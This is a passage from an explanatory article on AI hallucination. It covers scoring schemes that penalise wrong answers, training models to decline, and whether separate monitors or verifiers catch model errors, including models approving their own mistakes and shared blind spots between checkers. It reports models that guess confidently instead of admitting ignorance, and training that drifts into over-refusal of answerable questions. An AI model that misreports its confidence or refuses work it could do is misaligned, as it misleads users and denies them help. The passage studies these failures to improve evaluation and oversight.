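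Another objection is that tests for hallucination already exist. The reply is that a few specialized tests can't outweigh the many popular ones that reward guessing, so the popular ones have to change. In some tests, models are also required to state their confidence. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. But a model can be perfectly calibrated and still give users only wrong answers, if it states 0% confidence each time.

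Choosing the penalty for a wrong answer is harder, because an invented meaning for an acronym does little harm while an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone. OpenAI's December 2025 published rules for its models ranked a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but did not quantify the differences. An open rubric avoids this problem within a test because the penalty is written in the question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that outside a test, users rarely say how sure they want the model to be. A model could therefore follow every stated penalty and still guess freely in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with unstated penalties, chosen to suit each question, could measure whether a model accounts for the stakes without being told them, but someone would have to put numbers on the harm.

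They also concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and declined is crude. For example, "I would guess 1932" gives the user more information than "I don't know" and is less misleading than "1932".

The experiment is also limited because the researchers trained no models. It shows which scoring systems would favour a check against errors, but not whether developers would respond by building models that guess less. A public ranking that penalizes errors offers some evidence on this.

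### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

The first version of the test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has one short, exact answer. Models answer without web search or other tools. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, without specifying how much better.

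A second language model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If R, P, W and D are the numbers of right, partial, wrong and declined answers, and N is their total, then

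accuracy = R / N

net score = 100 · (R − W) / N

hallucination rate = W / (P + W + D).

The net score uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, so answering raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% confident. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Unlike the denominator of selective risk, this one excludes right answers and includes declined questions.

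In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score of 36 models, at 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort was one of the two most accurate models, answering 39% of questions correctly. But its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly and its net score was about −10. A program that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a smaller penalty could reduce the advantage of declining everything. With half a point off for each error, a model that answered every question and got half of them right would score 25 instead of 0.

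Gemini 3 Pro then took first place despite a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It led the ranking because it answered many questions correctly, but it rarely declined to answer the ones it couldn't.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous ones, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

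### Two rankings of the same models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as having the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between these figures means that it answered 12% of the questions incorrectly. Since it failed to get 21% of the questions right, its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding in the published figures). Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4% each.

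*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes Carbon's rate as the lowest for any model with an accuracy of at least 45%, so at most about 2.3% of its answers were wrong. Its accuracy can't be much above 65%, or its net score would be among the top three. The table assumes Carbon's accuracy is 55% and adds an invented model with very low accuracy.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers | Net score |
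|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 55% accurate | 55 | 1.9 | 43.1 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 53 |
| Invented small model | 2 | 8 | 90 | 8.2% | 80% | −6 |

The two rankings differ because the hallucination rate applies only to questions that a model doesn't get right. With A for accuracy and h for the hallucination rate, both as fractions,

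net score = 100 · (A − h·(1 − A)).

For Fable 5.2, 1 − A is only 0.21. Even if it had never declined and had got the other 21 questions in every 100 wrong, its 79 correct answers would have given it a net score of 58, still above Carbon's assumed 53.

Whether a user should prefer Fable 5.2 depends on how harmful an error would be. With a penalty of L, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12L and Carbon, on the same assumption, scores 55 − 1.9L. The scores are equal when L is about 2.4, a threshold of 0.70. At the 0.75 threshold used earlier, Carbon would lead 49 to 43. If Carbon's accuracy were 45%, it would overtake Fable 5.2 at a threshold of 0.78, and if it were 65%, at 0.57. This comparison rescores the same answers at each penalty, but Fable 5.2 might decline more often if the prompt stated a higher penalty.

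The invented model shows that a model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining almost every question. Four in five of its answers are wrong, but its hallucination rate is far lower than Fable 5.2's. In the published ranking, LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A program that always returned "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%. The hallucination rate therefore means little without the accuracy, and comparing only models above a minimum accuracy, as Voss does, is a sensible precaution.

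The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of declining it. It would make the same number of errors, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% (12/21) to 60% (12/20).

### What happened when a main ranking penalized errors

Kalai and colleagues want the main rankings to penalize errors, and Artificial Analysis partly does this in its Intelligence Index, a general score out of 100. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the Index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A program that declined every question would earn all 5 points for avoiding hallucinations and none for accuracy.

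With this combination, one more right answer can slightly lower the Index for a model as accurate as Fable 5.2. In the last example, the extra right answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy and subtract 0.14 for the higher hallucination rate. The net score doesn't have this fault, because a right answer always raises it.

Google's results fit the argument that such scoring changes behaviour. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 points on the Index, 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and attributed the gains to fewer hallucinations and better performance as an agent. At the current weights, though, cutting the hallucination rate from 88% to 4% would add only about 4 points, so most of the rise must have come from other improvements. Google may also have had other reasons to make its models decline more, such as complaints from users.

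Some of Anthropic's models have instead become more prone to hallucination. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and was more accurate than Claude Fable 5, but also hallucinated more.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
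| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43.4 | −0.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43.4 | −4.2 |

The newer model gave 1.8 percentage points more right answers and 1.8 points more wrong ones, which left its net score unchanged because the penalty for a wrong answer was 1. A penalty of 3 would have clearly lowered the score. Anthropic describes a similar change in another model, Mythos 5.1, which declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score.

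### Training a model to decline

A model's size predicts how much it knows much better than it predicts how willing it is to decline. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, was only 16% accurate, but its hallucination rate was 26% and its net score was higher than that of GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. Jackson and colleagues suggest using such models where a search tool can handle the questions they decline.

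The simplest way to train a model to decline is to collect questions, find out which ones it gets wrong, and train it to reply "I don't know" to those. Cheang and colleagues found with Llama 3 8B that this training can fail to prevent errors that come from familiar associations, and can also reduce the number of questions the model answers correctly.

The other way is to build the penalty into reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a question, a grader scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Suppose a model is right in 30% of its attempts at a question. With no penalty, its answers score 0.3 on average and declining scores 0, so training makes the model answer more often. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, its answers average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so training makes it decline more often. The model has to decline at least sometimes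 at the start, because training can only strengthen replies that the model already produces.

A penalty doesn't teach the model which questions it can answer. To distinguish them, it needs an internal signal, such as the "known answer" features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppose a model would get 90% of the questions right in one half of a set and 10% in the other, and each error loses it 3 points.

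| | What the model learns to do | Average score | Right answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can tell the halves apart | Answer the first half and decline the second | 0.30 | 45 |
| It can't tell them apart | Decline everything | 0 | 0 |

If the model can't distinguish the two halves, each answer has an even chance of being correct, and answering would score 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 on average. Declining every question then scores best, even though the model could answer half of them correctly. A strict penalty combined with a weak signal therefore leads to over-refusal. The hallucination rate would fall to zero, so a developer who looked only at that rate would consider this a complete success.

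Liquid AI, which makes small models that run on phones and laptops, used reinforcement learning to make LFM2.5-8B-A1B decline questions beyond its reliable knowledge. The Daily Pac's *Liquid AI Releases LFM2.5-8B-A1B* (2026) describes a reward based on avg@k, a model's average result over k attempts at the same question. This average estimates how likely the model is to be right, so it can help separate what the model knows from lucky guesses. The hallucination rate, which is the share of missed questions that the model answered wrongly, fell from 92.5% for its predecessor to 36.5%.

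For example, if both models had answered 15% of questions correctly, wrong answers would have fallen from about 79% of all questions to 31%. But the developers also changed other parts of the training, and the rate doesn't show how many right answers the new model lost by declining to answer.

Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model on new facts first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it.

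### Questions that nobody can answer

Every AA-Omniscience question has an answer, so answering correctly is always better than declining. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built AbstentionBench to test whether models decline when that is the best response. Its 20 collections of questions include some that have no known answer, leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise, ask for a subjective judgement as if it were a fact, or depend on outdated information.

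Among the 20 models tested, larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length made them 24% worse at declining on average, even in mathematics and science, the focus of such training. A carefully written prompt made models decline more often, but the researchers concluded that it did not fix the models' inability to reason about uncertainty.

The effect of reasoning training is what one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument. Developers often train models to reason on problems whose answers a program can check, and reward only correct answers. A model trained this way on thousands of solvable problems is never rewarded for replying that a problem lacks a necessary number. When a number is missing, the model may assume a value and solve the resulting problem.

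A model that reasons more doesn't necessarily guess more, at least on questions that have answers. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% |

As effort increased, the model got slightly more questions right without giving more wrong answers. This improvement came from letting one trained model think for longer, while the AbstentionBench result concerns how developers train the model.

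## Whether a separate monitor does better than the model's own confidence

A model trained to decline needs no second program, while Aletheia uses a second model call to check every finished proof. The table compares the monitors in the nine cases.

| Case | Evidence | Access to the base model | Extra cost per output | Fallback | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheque reader | How far the best reading is ahead of its rivals | Penalties of all readings | Almost none | An operator reads the cheque | An amount outside every area the reader considered |
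| Image classifier with a guaranteed error rate | How far the top category is ahead of its rivals | Output probabilities | Almost none | Left to the operator | Confident errors, especially when the inputs change |
| Taxiing aircraft | GPS, acceleration or a second vision program | None | Small, plus the sensors | Slow down or stop | Anything the other sensors can't measure |
| Eye screening (IDx-DR) | Focus, exposure and area of the picture | None | Small, but retakes cost time | New pictures, then referral | A wrong diagnosis of a clear picture |
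| Semantic entropy | Agreement in meaning among ten answers | Text only | About ten more answers | No answer | Errors that the model repeats |
| Probes | Activations | Full internal access | Almost none | "I don't know" | False answers about familiar subjects |
| Stated confidence | A percentage that the model writes | Text only | A few tokens | Stop or return to an earlier step | Errors the model states with high confidence |
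| Aletheia | The finished proof, without the reasoning behind it | Text only | One or more long model calls | Another attempt, then "No solution found" | Convincing flaws, and valid proofs of the wrong statement |
| Training to decline | Any internal sign of doubt that training can use | Control of the training | None | "I don't know" | Questions the model mistakes for ones it can answer |

Only the aircraft and eye-screening monitors use evidence that is independent of the base model. Aletheia's verifier is a separate call, but it runs on the same family of models as the generator.

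### Specialised detectors and plain softmax confidence

Research on failures of image classifiers was long split among four fields, each with its own tests. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared methods from all four. They trained classifiers on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples, and tested them on ordinary pictures, corrupted pictures, unseen varieties of known classes, and new classes. They compared the methods by AURC, the error rate among delivered outputs averaged over all levels of coverage.

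None of the published methods beat the softmax score across the whole range of tests. ConfidNet, for example, adds a part to the classifier that learns to predict the probability of the true class. Its AURC (lower is better) was 14.3% on ordinary wildlife pictures, against 6.2% for softmax, but 0.5% on tissue samples, against 1.0% for softmax. Averaging the softmax values over 50 runs, with random parts of the network switched off each time, often improved results slightly.

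A second specialised method measures how far an image's activations are from those typical of each class. The table gives the AURC for this method and for softmax on a large pretrained network that sorts photographs into 100 categories.

| Test pictures | Softmax | Distance from typical activations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
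| New classes, from a similar collection | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, from a more varied collection | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The distance helped with some new classes, where every output is wrong, but did worse when the classifier could still get unusual pictures right.

Some earlier comparisons may also have understated how good the softmax score is. When a network is very confident, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top softmax value to exactly 1, so many different scores become ties. On one collection, these ties lowered the softmax score's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86, and storing the numbers with 64 bits fixed the problem.

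The AURC gives a lot of weight to a few confident errors, as Traub and colleagues later objected, so small differences in these figures mean little. Dang and colleagues found that even a good score can miss many errors if the threshold is badly set. In later work, additional networks have helped most consistently, as in Rabanser and Papernot's averaged classifiers and in SPROUT, but they multiply the computation.

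### How good a language model's own signals can be

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva et al., 2024) compares more than two dozen confidence scores on question answering, translation, summarization and fact-checking. Its main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if the score rejects the worst outputs first, 0 if it does no better than random rejection, and negative if it does worse. The table shows averages for two base models with 7 and 12 billion parameters.

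| Output length in characters | Probability of the answer | Semantic entropy | Average agreement between sampled answers | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.78 | −0.16 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 | −0.03 |

For very short answers, the probability the model assigned to its answer worked as well as any other method and required no extra computation. For longer outputs, sampling several answers was worth the extra computation. This difference may partly reflect the type of task rather than length, since the shortest outputs were mostly answers to multiple-choice questions. P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, was useless, but Kadavath and colleagues had already found that it needs larger models.

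Combining such scores helps a little. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, trained small classifiers on token probabilities, agreement between samples and self-judgements from four GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 models. The best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, and gains appeared with as few as 100 labelled answers. On programming problems, the AUROC rose by only 0.01 to 0.02, although the researchers chose the single score after seeing the results, which gave it an advantage. When they trained the combination on one dataset and tested it on a related one, it still did better in 23 of 28 settings. Combining only the token-probability scores from a single answer brought limited benefit, presumably because they all come from the same numbers.

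A model doesn't seem to have much of an advantage in predicting whether its own answers are correct. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a separate language model trained on records of many models' right and wrong answers. This model predicted correctness better than models trained to predict their own, and better than the stated confidence of much larger models.

### Checking one's own answers or another model's

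A model can also read a finished answer and approve or reject it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 37 models from seven families and nine sets of problems. Its measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the approved answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In the 1,000-output example at the start, where the base model was right 90% of the time, the gain is 97.6% − 90%, or 7.6 percentage points.

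The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. Checkers approved more wrong answers the more their own solutions resembled those they were checking. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

One explanation is that reasoning models have already checked their work before they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a Qwen3 answer still contains an error, the model's own check has often already missed it, so a second check by the same model is less likely to find it.

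A model could approve more of its own errors because they are harder for any checker to spot, rather than because it favours its own answers. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Verification Mirage*. Six small models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how hard each error was to spot, the odds of approving a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the checker had written it. A checker that approved half of the comparable errors by other models would approve 70–90% of its own.

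Even when the model solved the problem again without seeing its first answer, the new answer matched or was compatible with the original error 79% of the time.

The evidence from stronger models is less clear. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models check individual steps in difficult mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors were probably hard for any checker to find. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, marked nearly every step as correct, whichever model had written it.

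Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared review by the same model with review by outside models on 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. According to the logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30. A new session of Opus did about as well as GPT-5.4 at finding the errors, with no significant difference in F1 score. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than Opus.

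The two strong reviewers found partly different errors, though. Together, one review from each found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the advantage may come from GPT-5.4's ability as well as its independence. Planted errors may also differ from the errors a model makes on its own. Song excluded one set of reviews because its origin was uncertain, and could not fully verify the other reviews by the original model.

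Self-checking has advantages that these comparisons can hide. The checker is never weaker than the model it checks, and no text has to leave the system. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that having a model check its own answers substantially improved rejection on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with the largest gains for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Elsewhere the results varied with the model and the wording of the prompt, so an operator would have to test self-checking on their own task.

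### What shared errors do to the error rate

A monitor that makes the same mistakes as the base model will approve them. In the 1,000-output example, the monitor accepts 20 of the 100 wrong outputs and 810 right ones, so 2.4% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

Now suppose the monitor shares half of the base model's errors, perhaps because both learned the same misconceptions, and always approves those. It misses all 50 shared errors and 20% of the other 50, or 60 in total. The error rate among delivered outputs is 60/870, or 6.9%.

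In general, let e be the base error rate, f the false alarm rate, s the share of errors that the monitor shares, and m its miss rate on the rest. The monitor misses a share M of all errors, where

M = s + (1 − s)·m,

and the error rate among delivered outputs is

e·M / (e·M + (1 − e)(1 − f)).

A common remedy is to add a second monitor and deliver an output only if both approve it. The last column of the table applies if the second monitor has the same blind spot as the first and is otherwise independent of it.

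| Errors that the monitor shares | Error rate with one monitor | Error rate with two |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| 75% | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| 100% | 11.0% | 12.1% |

When no errors are shared, the second monitor catches four-fifths of the errors the first one misses. When half are shared, it lowers the error rate by only 0.2 points, while the number of correct outputs rejected rises from 90 to 171. In the last row, the monitors are worse than none because they reject only correct outputs. Improving the first monitor doesn't help much either, since the error rate in the 50% row would still be 5.8% even if that monitor caught every error it didn't share.

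Real monitors rarely share an error completely or not at all. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for partial overlap. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of a set of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

of the claims. If each accepts 20% and ρ is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Reducing ρ to 0.26 would lower the figure to 8.2%, while reducing both error rates to 15% would lower it to 6.8%. A more accurate checker can therefore be worth more than a more different one.

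### How much language models' errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

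Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. This affects monitors because a checker that arrives at the same wrong answer as the base model will mark it as right. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it is not the share of all errors that a checker would miss. If a checker would fail half of the questions that the base model fails, and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, it would approve 30% of the base model's errors for this reason.

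Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing a checker from another model family reduces shared errors. They had 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters judge the same true and false claims, and trained probes on the models' activations. With one kind of probe, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs within a family. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the two models come from different families.

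In the same study, using activations didn't make two monitors' errors more independent. When both kinds of monitor accepted the same share of claims overall, two probes reading activations both accepted 9.1% of false claims, while two monitors giving written verdicts both accepted 13.3%. Almost all of the difference came from the probes' greater accuracy, because their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts.

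Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2. The figure can never exceed 1/0.391, or 2.6, however many similar judges join. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, against 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and some items were ambiguous, so part of this overlap may be reasonable disagreement with the majority.

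Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems with definite answers, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so pairwise figures can understate how often a whole group fails. No method that picks one of the models' answers could have exceeded 94.8% accuracy. This limit doesn't apply to rejection in the same way, because if the models gave different wrong answers, their disagreement would be a good reason to withhold the output.

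### When a separate monitor is worth its cost

A separate monitor helps most when its evidence differs from the model's. For example, fog or shadow can make a vision network misjudge an aircraft's position, but neither affects the GPS signal, so comparing the two positions can expose the error. Checking one company's language model with another's helps much less, since both have probably learned from many of the same texts.

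A separate monitor also helps more when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions of fact. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. Checking a factual answer usually takes the same knowledge as giving it. Lean's kernel is an extreme case, because it can check a proof without using any information about how it was found.

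An operator can sometimes make checking easier without changing the model. Jin and colleagues had a model compare its answer with an alternative and write a neutral question about the visible difference between them. A new session of the same model then answered that question from the image without seeing either answer, and the system kept the original answer only if the new session's answer supported it. The share of wrong answers approved was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that had the model judge without seeing its first answer.

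The remaining condition is that the monitor has access to facts the base model lacks. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking long tasks, explains how the same model can gain this advantage as a checker. When several attempts at a task disagree on a value, the checker can look it up in a source or recalculate it. The model had the same tools during those attempts but no reason to use them on that value. People can also give the checker a list of requirements that every attempt might have missed.

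When none of these conditions holds, the model's own confidence is often the better choice because it takes almost no extra computation. The model already calculates the probability of a short answer, or a classifier's softmax value, when it produces the output. A second model may add only a few points of accuracy while roughly doubling the computation.

Before adopting a separate monitor, an operator can run it on a sample of the base model's known errors and count how many it misses. Errors from another model would not be a reliable substitute, particularly if the monitor and the base model are related.

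Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without labels. An operator has both models judge pairs of opposite claims, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the researchers' datasets, 8–37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written verdicts were false, and this check could prove without labels that at least 2–11% were. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those look the same as two correct verdicts.
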